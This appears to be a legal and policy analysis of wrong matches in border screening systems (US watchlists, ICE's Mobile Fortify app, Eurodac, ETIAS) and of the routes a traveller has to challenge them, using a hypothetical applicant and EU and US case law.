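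By then the State Department had revoked her student visa. One of its officials had complained in an email about a stack of pending revocations that were based on FBI entries and contained almost no derogatory information. The official saw no practical way to find out why the FBI was interested in these people, and proposed revoking the visas as a precaution.

In 2009 Ibrahim applied for a visa to take part in her own lawsuit against the government. A consular officer refused it under the terrorism provisions of immigration law and wrote "Terrorist" on the form. Kelley learned of his mistake only in September 2013, when Ibrahim's lawyers questioned him. At the trial that December, the government conceded that she was not a threat to national security. Her daughter, an American citizen who was due to testify, could not board her flight from Kuala Lumpur.

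The central watchlist supplied data to systems for visas, border checks and local police, and to systems used by Canada and Australia. Alsup compared an entry in it to "a bad credit report that will never go away". He ordered the agencies to search their databases and remove every trace of Kelley's mistake.

No reviewer could have caught this error by comparing identities, because the passenger at the airport was the woman on the list. The State Department could have caught it by asking for the reasons, but it treated the FBI's interest as a reason in itself.

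The public findings do not establish how much the original mistake on the form contributed to each later visa decision. Kelley had meant to put Ibrahim on other lists, so she would have attracted some attention anyway. In 2009 officials also put her back on the central watchlist under a secret exception to the usual standard of suspicion.

### Mobile Fortify

ICE began using a face-recognition app called Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025, according to the AI Incident Database (2026). An agent photographs someone in the street, and the app sends the picture to a matching service that CBP uses for travellers. If the service finds no match, the agent can photograph the person's fingers and search the government's largest biometric collection. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* bases its description of these steps on a government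 privacy document. According to that document, people have no opportunity to decline, and the government keeps their photographs for 15 years even if no match is found.

User manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* show that the app links records from the State Department, CBP, the FBI and individual states. A wrong match could therefore give an agent a detailed and convincing file about somebody else.

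Journalists have reported at least two wrong matches. During an immigration raid in Oregon in about October 2025, officers scanned a woman and got two different names, both wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*, which relies on testimony by a CBP official. Mother Jones' *A knock on the window and a glimpse of America's surveillance future* (2026) describes the other case. On 7 January 2026, about a dozen agents approached Abdikafi Abdurahman Abdullahi, a Somali American US citizen, as he waited in his car near Minneapolis airport. He says the app identified him as someone called "Ali". The agents tried to scan him again, could not identify him and walked away.

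IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech* reports a third case, in which agents in Chicago stopped Jesus Gutiérrez, a 23-year-old citizen who had no physical identification with him, and handcuffed him in their car. They ignored his protests, but when they scanned his face, they conceded that he was telling the truth. They let him go after about an hour.

404 Media reports that ICE has told lawmakers the app gives a "definitive" determination of immigration status and deserves more trust than a birth certificate. Bennie Thompson, a senior Democrat in Congress, said ICE officials had told his side that an officer may ignore evidence of citizenship if the app identifies someone as an alien. Agents have in some cases disregarded documents that contradicted the app, according to tportal's *Aplikacija izazvala pobunu*, a Croatian article based on Guardian reporting. The agents in Minneapolis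 did not treat "Ali" as definitive, so practice evidently varies.

In all three cases, agents stopped or detained the person before using the app. The accounts are good evidence that the app can return wrong names, and in Gutiérrez's account, agents believed a scan after refusing to believe a citizen. But the accounts do not show that a false match caused a detention. Such detentions may have happened without becoming public, because people ICE detains may never learn what the app reported.

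The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs both agencies, says the app uses a high matching threshold and searches only limited immigration databases, tportal reports. A high threshold is hard to evaluate without knowing how many faces the app searches. Suppose it compared each photograph with 200 million stored images, at a threshold that produces one false match per billion comparisons. By the formula for one-to-many searches, about 18% of people who were not in the collection would get a false match. The real figure could be far lower if the app searches fewer images or uses a stricter threshold.

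DHS had not disclosed an error rate when Mother Jones published its article in March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain*, Congress's auditors found the required information in the department's January 2026 inventory of AI systems, but the inventory gives little detail about how well the enforcement tools perform.

Mobile Identify, a related app for local police, displays an instruction after each scan, either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let the person go, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. An officer who simply follows that instruction has not reviewed the match. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reports that ICE plans to give a face-recognition app that checks immigration status to potentially more than a thousand agencies. It is unclear how ICE would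 train their officers or whether anyone could challenge a wrong match.

Even a correct face match does not by itself justify arresting an immigrant without a warrant. Agents also need reason to believe that the person is likely to escape before they can obtain one, and a match gives no information about that. In February 2026, a federal court in Oregon found a pattern of arrests in which agents had not assessed each person's likelihood of escape, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The court's injunction concerns the arrests and not the app, and the government has appealed.

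### Fingerprint matches in Eurodac

Eurodac stores the fingerprints of people who apply for asylum in Europe or cross its external border irregularly. Authorities use it mainly to determine which state must examine an asylum claim. Suppose a man applies in the Netherlands and his fingerprints match a set in Eurodac that Croatia registered two months earlier. The Dutch authorities can then ask Croatia to take him back without examining why he fled. Under the Dublin Regulation, which governed these requests until mid-2026, Croatia was treated as having accepted responsibility if it did not reply within two weeks.

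A false match could therefore send someone to a country he had never entered. To prevent this, Eurodac's rules require a trained fingerprint expert to check the result immediately. The EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA) reported in its 2018 work on biometric databases that wrong matches had still occurred, and that authorities did not always have an expert check matches. It also warned that applicants find it hard to rebut a match because officials trust biometric data so much.

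A fingerprint expert cannot correct a mistake in the details recorded with the prints. If a busy officer in Croatia attached one man's fingerprints to another man's details, his prints taken later in the Netherlands would still match. The applicant would have to prove that the name, date or place in the file was wrong, perhaps with a train ticket or a witness from another country.

Nobody knows how often any of this happens. States must report false matches to the Commission and eu-LISA, but they can report only those that somebody notices. An authority that skips the expert check will notice fewer errors, so its record will look better than a careful authority's.

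FRA's findings show that the safeguard can fail, but not how often wrong matches lead to wrong transfers. Fingerprints remain a much more reliable sign of identity than a name transliterated from Arabic or Tigrinya. Without Eurodac, an asylum office would have to rely more on interviews and documents, which can also be wrong.

### Harms to particular rights

Refusal of boarding is documented in the Ibrahim case. It will probably happen under ETIAS too, since airlines will have to turn away passengers who lack an authorisation. The harm ranges from a lost holiday to a lost degree or job. Elena could apply again after a refusal, but she might miss a wedding or funeral while waiting for the second decision.

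People have also been detained after a match. Ibrahim spent two hours in custody, and Brandon Mayfield spent 14 days in custody after the FBI misread a fingerprint, although his case began with a crime scene and not a border. Legal scholars predict that states might detain people who arrive at a land border without a valid ETIAS authorisation. A wrong Eurodac match could also lead to detention, because states can detain some asylum seekers before transferring them.

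There is less evidence on family separation. Ibrahim's daughter missed a flight to her mother's trial, but this did not separate the family for long. The more serious cases are predictions. A refused authorisation could keep a grandmother from a birth, or a mistaken transfer could send an asylum seeker away from the city where his brother lives. Article 44 could help the grandmother if the state accepted that her reason was humanitarian, but she would have to know about the exception.

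Discrimination can enter before or after a match. In the opinion article *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push*, Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed (2026) argue that the technology affects Black migrants disproportionately. Abdullahi's experience supports part of their argument, because an agent remarked on his accent during the encounter. Even an app that is equally accurate for Black and white people will misidentify more Black people if agents scan more of them. For example, if agents scan 9,000 Black people and 1,000 white people, and the app wrongly matches 1% of each group, it will misidentify 90 Black people and ten white people.

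There is documentary evidence that risk rules select people unequally, but little evidence of the effects. The Canadian border agency's national security rules, taken together, concentrated on one kind of passenger, and the British visa tool used nationality. Neither fact shows how many people the authorities refused or searched without good reason. ETIAS could harm people from a particular city or occupation in a similar way, but no one can measure that before the system starts.

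People are predicted to lose access to asylum in two ways, even though they keep the legal right to it. A journalist from a visa-exempt country might match a risk rule, be refused, and be unable to board a plane to the EU, where he could have asked for protection. His fear of persecution might even make him look like an immigration risk, because he does not intend to go home on time. A person with a wrong Eurodac match has already reached the EU but may have to pursue the claim in the wrong country, where a lawyer and witnesses are harder to find.

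### The authorities' defence

The law leaves most decisions to national authorities, except where an entry ban or another state's negative opinion obliges them to refuse. Passenger Information Units also dismiss most PNR matches. But police and border guards mostly see the matches that a unit has accepted, so how often they disagree with those matches would be better evidence of whether a confirmed match steers them than how often units dismiss matches.

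The strongest part of the defence is the comparison with what officers would do without the technology. According to The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology*, a DHS spokeswoman called Mobile Fortify a lawful tool that supports accurate identification, and officials say it has led to fewer detentions of people with legal status. Gutiérrez's release fits that claim, because agents had already handcuffed him on their own judgement and a computer helped to correct them. The Canadian border agency's files also showed that selection by officers alone can be harder to check than selection by a computer.

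But officials have used the app more than 100,000 times without publishing the numbers that would support their claim. DHS could compare the share of detained people who turned out to have legal status before and after agents received the app. It would also have to count the people agents stopped only because they had the app to scan them. An app can make each stop more accurate and still increase the total number of mistakes if it leads agents to make many more stops.

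### Evidence that would separate steering from justified agreement

If a National Unit refuses 12% of applicants who meet a risk rule, it may have been following the rule too closely or it may have found a real problem in each file. An authority could separate these explanations by giving officers comparable closed applications, with decisions that have no effect on anyone. The refusal rates here are invented:

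| Applications | What happens to them | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
| No match | Automatic approval | 0% |
| No match, chosen at random | Full review | 4% |
| Risk-rule match | Full review with the match hidden | 7% |
| Risk-rule match | Full review with the match shown | 12% |

The 4% would be refusals that a search produces even among ordinary applicants. The rise from 4% to 7% would come from something in the flagged files. Showing officers the match would account for the last five percentage points. To justify those extra refusals, the authority would need evidence that the rule predicts risk better than an officer can from the same file. For a record match, the comparison would be harder to interpret, because hiding an alert also hides real information about the person.

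ETIAS might also provide a natural experiment. Suppose a rule for overstaying covers applicants aged 18 to 30. Applicants aged 30 and 31 from the same city and occupation should be very similar, but only the 30-year-olds would match. Suppose also that National Units refuse 20% of the 30-year-olds, while the system approves all the 31-year-olds and 2% of them overstay. The 30-year-olds would presumably have overstayed at about the same rate, so at least 18 of every 20 people refused would have gone home on time.

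This method would be much weaker for terrorism or drug smuggling, because cases are rare and many remain undiscovered. Frontex would also need enough applicants on each side of the age limit, and would have to check that people had not changed their answers to avoid the rule. Applicants can misstate their occupation more easily than their age, which is in their passport.

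## How a traveller can challenge a reviewed match

Suppose Portugal's National Unit refuses Elena Marković's ETIAS application after a risk-rule match, five weeks before she is due to fly to Lisbon. She has never overstayed anywhere and wants the decision reversed. To challenge it, she first has to find out why the officer refused her application.

### The refusal notice

Under the European Union's *Article 38 Notification on the issue or refusal of a travel authorisation* (2020), the notice to Elena must state the legal ground for the refusal, the appeal deadline, and whom to contact about her personal data. On the form annexed to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/102* (2022), the officer must select at least one ground from a list. Some are specific, such as missing an interview or failing to answer a request for documents within ten days, but Elena's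 would be "illegal immigration risk".

Some applicants would learn more than others. If the ground is an alert in the Schengen Information System, the form has a space for the state that entered the alert. If another state objected to the application, the officer has to name that state. But the form has no line for a match with a risk rule, Europol's data, Interpol's databases or the ETIAS watchlist. Elena would learn of her match only if the officer mentioned it in the compulsory statement of facts.

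A statement of specific reasons would help a traveller a great deal. She could answer both points in "You have had your job for two weeks and did not tell us where you would stay", but "Your personal circumstances indicate an illegal immigration risk" gives her nothing specific to answer.

Language is a smaller obstacle. The European Parliament and Council require the National Unit to explain the appeal procedure in an official language of the applicant's country. The refusal itself comes in EU languages, normally including English, French or German. Elena could therefore read the appeal procedure in Serbian but might need a translator to understand the refusal.

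A traveller may not suspect that a risk rule was involved. Karaiskou and Vavoula, in *Extrajudicial and Judicial Remedies in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, count 18 items of information that the ETIAS Central Unit must give the public, and profiling is not among them. They consider visa applicants worse off. The EU's visa database will also use risk rules, but the standard refusal form predates them. A risk-rule match could lie behind any of four boxes on the form, and officers can leave the additional remarks field blank.

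### How much of the match the authority has to explain

The CJEU set a higher standard for passenger screening in *Ligue des droits humains*. Under paragraph 210, a passenger must be able to understand how the risk criteria and the programs applying them work, so that she can decide "with full knowledge of the relevant facts" whether to go to court. The authority does not have to reveal the criteria themselves at this stage. If she sues, paragraph 211 entitles the court to examine all the grounds and evidence behind the decision. She may examine them too, except where state security is at risk.

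Karaiskou and Vavoula infer that the authority must also tell people that a computer processed their data and explain the result in their own case. The duty to tell them about the processing is hard to dispute, because people can't decide whether to challenge criteria they don't know exist. The duty to explain the individual result goes further than the Court's wording, and an authority could argue that paragraph 210 requires only a general account of how the system works.

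An officer could at least safely give Elena a general account of why she matched. The ETIAS regulation already lists the traits Frontex may use, so the officer could write that her age, residence and occupation together matched a rule about overstaying, without revealing which ages or cities the rule covers. She would then know to send evidence about her job and past trips. She would still have to sue before anyone showed her the rule, so she would have to pay a lawyer before she knew how strong her case was.

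Paragraphs 210 and 211 rest on the right to effective judicial protection, which also applies to ETIAS. Governments may rely more heavily on the security exception there, since security is one of ETIAS's purposes. Karaiskou and Vavoula argue that the exception covers only state security, not public security in general, so it could apply to a rule aimed at terrorists. On their reading, Portugal could not refuse to show Elena a rule about overstaying once she had sued.

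A newer judgment gives some people a right to a more specific explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The CJEU held that the credit company had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but sending her a complex formula would not.

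That last method works badly for secret risk rules. If Elena learned that she would not have matched if she had been 31, or if she had been a nurse, she would know much of the rule, and a smuggling ring could work out the rest from a few more refusals. The Court's approach to trade secrets is more useful here. A company that claims secrecy must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A Portuguese judge could do the same with a Frontex rule.

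But the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet* applies to people subject to a solely automated decision, and an officer signed Elena's refusal. She would first have to persuade a court that the officer relied so heavily on the match that the *SCHUFA* reasoning applied. Even then, EU or national law may restrict access to protect public security. A PNR passenger would find it even harder, because the police data protection directive gives people access to their data but no right to an explanation of the logic.

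Article 86 of the AI Act avoids the problem with "solely" because it applies even if an officer takes the final decision. It covers decisions that an authority bases on output from most kinds of high-risk AI system, including those that assess the risk posed by travellers. Anyone significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can ask the authority to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU and national law can provide exceptions to this right too. Elena would not have the right if the system falls outside the Act's definition of AI, and the late deadline for the large EU databases may postpone it for years. The explanation would also come from the National Unit, which may never have received the evidence behind the rule.

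### Refusals caused by another state's objection

*R.N.N.S. and K.A.* (2020) shows what an applicant can demand when the refusing authority did not make the real decision. The Dutch authorities refused visas to an Egyptian man who wanted to visit his Dutch wife's parents in the Netherlands, because Hungary had objected, and to a Syrian woman living in Saudi Arabia who wanted to visit her children in the Netherlands, because Germany had objected. The standard form grouped together threats to public policy, internal security, public health and international relations, so neither applicant could tell from it what they were accused of doing.

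The CJEU held that a refusal based on another state's objection must identify that state and the specific ground, and give the essence of that state's reasons where appropriate. The refusal must also name an authority that can tell the applicant how to challenge the objection in that state.

The Court then divided the review between the courts of two countries. Dutch judges can check that the authorities followed the consultation procedure and gave reasons, and that the objection really concerned the applicant. Only the courts of the objecting state can judge whether the objection was justified.

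That division suits record matches fairly well. If Germany refuses Elena because Italy objected, and the Italian record concerns another Elena Marković, a German judge can correct the mistake. If the record concerns her but is based on a bad tip, she needs a second lawyer in Italy. The European Commission adapted the ETIAS form to reflect this division. The form includes the name of the objecting state and a notice of the applicant's right to appeal against the negative opinion there. It has no separate field for the essence of the objection, so Elena would depend on the German officer to pass on what Italy had written.

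The judgment leaves a gap for ETIAS risk rules. Frontex writes the rules and verifies the matches but does not object to applications, and the form has no space to name it as the source of the rules or the verification. The form's only reference to Frontex is the email address of the agency's data protection officer.

### Elena's appeal and her complaints

Elena can appeal in Portugal and complain to two data protection bodies, each of which can examine only part of what happened:

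| Body | What it could examine | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal body or court in Portugal | Whether the refusal was lawful and properly reasoned | Declare a Frontex rule invalid, or judge another state's objection |
| Portugal's data protection authority | How the National Unit used her data | Grant the authorisation, or supervise Frontex |
| European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) | How Frontex used her data | Overturn the Portuguese refusal |

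The traveller should start by asking for her file. She can send the request to the Central Unit or the National Unit. Whichever receives it must answer within 30 days, and her flight leaves in 35 days. The deadline for an appeal depends on Portuguese law and might pass before the file arrives, so she may have to appeal first and add her arguments later.

In Portugal, Elena's best argument would probably be about the reasoning given for the refusal. If the officer had merely restated the ground on the form, she could cite *R.N.N.S. and K.A.* and the ban on automatic decisions about risk-rule matches. A court that agreed might only cancel the refusal and tell the National Unit to decide again, and the unit could then refuse her again with a better explanation. National law determines how far a judge could go beyond that and independently assess whether she would overstay.

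If she argued that the rule itself discriminated, the Portuguese court could not declare it invalid, because EU law does not allow national courts to invalidate the acts of EU bodies. A judge who thought Frontex had adopted an unlawful rule would have to refer the question to the CJEU. The judge would also need to see the rule, which the National Unit would have to produce.

Her complaint to Portugal's data protection authority would cost less, but might achieve little because all her data are correct. The authority could order the National Unit to correct a wrong birth date, or investigate whether it had kept her data for too long. A right to correct data helps people with record matches much more than people matched by a risk rule, unless the applicant caused the match by making a mistake, such as choosing the wrong occupation group. If the authority did not deal with her complaint, or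 left her without news for three months, she could take the authority to court.

The complaint to the EDPS is the most direct way to challenge Frontex's role. The EDPS could investigate whether Frontex had a lawful basis for the rule and had verified the match properly. It has to inform her of progress or the outcome within three months, and she could challenge its decision before the EU courts. Even if the EDPS found that Frontex had broken the law, the refusal would remain in force until the Portuguese authorities or a court withdrew it. She could put the finding before the Portuguese court if the case was still open.

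Karaiskou and Vavoula welcome the choice between the Central Unit and the National Unit, because an applicant who does not know which country holds her file can write to one EU office. They fear that the Central Unit will forward requests to the National Units in bulk. It could partly justify this by the regulation, which requires it to contact the responsible state when it finds evidence that data are wrong or were processed unlawfully. Forwarding would delay an applicant who chose the central office for convenience.

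Few people use such rights. According to Karaiskou and Vavoula, visa applicants made only a few dozen requests to see their data in the visa database between September 2011 and December 2015. In FRA's research, only 11% of about 570 visa applicants said they had been informed how the authorities would process their data. Some may also have feared that a request would count against them when they next applied. The low number of requests is therefore a poor measure of how many records were wrong.

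Many refused applicants will apply again. At €20 an application, this will often be the sensible choice for someone who would otherwise miss a holiday. Reapplying does not change the rule or the record of the first refusal.

### Who pays for the harm

Elena has lost €900 on flights and a hotel. If the refusal was unlawful, Portugal may have to compensate her under its own law and the EU principles on state liability. She would have to bring any claim against Frontex in the EU courts and prove that it committed a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, and that the breach directly caused her actual damage. Frontex can reply that Portugal made the decision, and Portugal can reply that it relied on a match Frontex had verified.

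Until recently, the case law favoured Frontex. *WS and Others v Frontex* concerns a Syrian Kurdish couple and their four children, who reached the Greek island of Milos on 9 October 2016. Five days later, at a reception centre, they said they wanted to apply for asylum. On 20 October they were flown to Türkiye in a return operation that Frontex coordinated. They later fled to Iraq, fearing that Türkiye would send them back to Syria.

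The family complained to Frontex's fundamental rights officer in January 2017. The officer closed the procedure in October 2020, after the Greek police refused to share the report of their internal investigation. The family then sued Frontex for about €136,000. They had also taken Greece to the European Court of Human Rights, and in a settlement Greece agreed to pay each of them €12,500.

The General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed the claim against Frontex in September 2023 because it found no sufficiently direct causal link between the agency's conduct and the alleged harm. It did not decide whether Frontex had done anything wrong. The court reasoned that only member states can decide on asylum and returns, and that Frontex merely supplied technical and operational support. It held that Greece was, in principle, solely responsible for the flight, and that the family had chosen to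 move to Iraq and to hire a lawyer for the complaint.

On 18 December 2025, the CJEU set aside most of that judgment. It held that Frontex must verify that a written, enforceable return decision exists for every person a state wants to put on such a flight. This duty leaves the states' powers intact because Frontex checks only whether a decision exists, not whether it is right. Frontex had argued that it could trust documents from national authorities, but it admitted at the hearing that Greece had sent it only a list of people who had not applied for asylum, which was not evidence of return decisions.

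The CJEU also held that Greece's responsibility for the flight did not exclude Frontex's, because each can be liable for its own failures. A victim's later decision does not necessarily break the causal link either. The CJEU found that the General Court should have asked whether fleeing to Iraq was a reasonable response for a family in that position, and that it should not have treated the lawyer's fees, as a matter of principle, as the family's own choice.

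The family has not won yet, because the CJEU sent the case back to the General Court to examine the facts. The CJEU stressed that a breach of the duty to verify would not by itself prove that Frontex had caused the damage. The family had also argued that Frontex and Greece were jointly and severally liable, meaning that a victim can claim the full amount from either. The CJEU refused to consider this argument because the family had raised it too late.

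The Court of Justice described joint liability as an exception to the normal rules, citing *Kočner v Europol* (2024), in which it held Europol jointly liable with a member state, under Europol's own regulation, for unlawful data processing. A traveller's claim may therefore depend on which agency was responsible for her match. If unlawfully processed Europol data led to the match, she might be able to claim full compensation from Europol. In a claim against Frontex, she would probably have to show what harm Frontex's own failure caused.

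### Whether the reasoning extends to a match

Applying the judgment in *WS* to automated matches requires an argument by analogy, because the judgment does not concern them. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

The argument is strongest for a record match that the Central Unit wrongly confirmed. Frontex has its own duty to verify ETIAS matches, just as it had a duty to verify return decisions. Comparing a birth date and a birthplace does not require judging whether somebody poses a risk, so Frontex could not excuse itself by pointing to the states' power to decide. EU courts also find a serious breach more readily where a body had little discretion. If the Central Unit confirmed a match between Elena and an entry ban on a woman twenty years older, and the National Unit refused her as the law requires, Frontex's failure would have contributed directly to the refusal.

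Frontex would answer that the National Unit should have noticed the age difference. After *WS*, that defence is no longer enough on its own, since both authorities may be liable. It could still matter for causation, because the conduct complained of must be the determining cause of the damage. In *WS*, by the family's account, there was no return decision and Frontex coordinated the flight itself, whereas in ETIAS another officer is supposed to examine the file after Frontex has.

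This objection is stronger for risk rules. Elena would have to show that Frontex broke the law when it designed the rule, for example by discriminating, and that the rule led to her refusal. Without the match, she would have received her authorisation automatically. But the CJEU confirmed that a claimant must show more than that the damage would not have occurred without the unlawful conduct. In the invented example used earlier, officers refuse 12% of flagged applicants when they see the match and 7% when they don't. So 7 of every 12 refusals would have followed from a full review anyway, and Elena could not prove that hers was one of the other five.

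A court could reason differently if the National Unit had refused everyone who met the rule, because the rule would then have determined the result. Portugal would also be liable for the unit's failure to assess applicants individually, but after *WS* that would not automatically free Frontex from liability.

The Court's reasoning about victims' choices may help a few travellers. The Court drew on the particular vulnerability of asylum seekers, which Elena does not share, but it also observed that ordinary people cannot be expected to decide as rationally as experienced businesses. If she booked a more expensive flight for the following month because she reasonably expected to win her appeal, Frontex could not dismiss the cost simply by saying that she chose to book it.

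### Karaiskou and Vavoula's proposals

Karaiskou and Vavoula would change the notice first. After a database match, the officer should name the database and the state that entered the data, unless that database's rules forbid it. The applicant would then know where to ask for a correction. After a risk-rule match, the officer should describe how the system works, explain the match in plain language without revealing the indicators, and list the facts and legal points that the National Unit considered. They want visa refusals to disclose automated processing too. They also propose guidelines on which requests the Central Unit handles and which go to the National Units.

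Telling travellers which database produced the match would have almost no drawbacks and would help many people, although naming the ETIAS watchlist might warn a suspect. The authorities could make an exception for such cases and tell a court what they had withheld.

An explanation that leaves out the indicators is harder to write, and it could be so general that every flagged applicant receives the same paragraph. The list of facts that the officer considered is therefore the more valuable part of the proposal, because it shows when an officer considered nothing except the match. If the list contains only Elena's age, city and occupation, a judge can see that no individual assessment took place, whatever the rule was.

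Even with these changes, Elena would have to deal separately with the Portuguese court, the Portuguese data protection authority and the EDPS. Requiring the two data protection bodies to send their findings to the court hearing her appeal would also help.

### Redress and watchlists in the United States

In the United States, a traveller who has repeatedly missed flights or gone through long border checks can file one complaint about several agencies through the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP). Applicants receive a redress number to enter in future bookings, which helps the screening system tell them apart from listed people with similar names. An ETIAS appeal would not give this practical benefit to someone with a false record match.

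Applicants usually learn little about why they had trouble. The standard reply neither confirms nor denies that the person is on a watchlist. After a federal court found the procedure inadequate in 2014, the government changed it for American citizens and permanent residents whom it had barred from boarding. They can now find out whether they are on the no-fly list and may receive an unclassified summary of the reasons, though the government sometimes withholds some or all of them. Foreign visitors do not have that option. A visitor in Elena's position would learn more from the ETIAS form, which at least states a ground and provides for an appeal.

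Removal from a list may also be temporary. Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, says that FBI agents told him in Sudan that he was on the no-fly list and offered to help him get off it if he became an informant. He refused, and later sued. The government removed him from the list in 2016, while the case was pending, without explaining why he had been on it. It then argued that the court had nothing left to decide, and a government official declared that Fikre would not be put back on the list "based on the currently available information".

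In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously allowed Yonas Fikre to continue his challenge to his placement on the No Fly List. To end the case, the government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct he challenged. Its declaration that it would not relist him based on current information did not rule out relisting him if he did the same things again, such as attending a particular mosque. The Court did not decide whether the original listing was unlawful or whether he was entitled to know the reasons for it.

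The same difficulty could arise in Elena's appeal. If the National Unit issued her authorisation shortly before the hearing, a Portuguese court might close the case as pointless. She could fly to Lisbon, but no judge would have examined the rule, which could flag her again when she next applied. Nine years after police stopped her at the airport, Rahinah Ibrahim obtained a more lasting correction, because a judge ordered the American agencies to remove the original mistake from all their databases.
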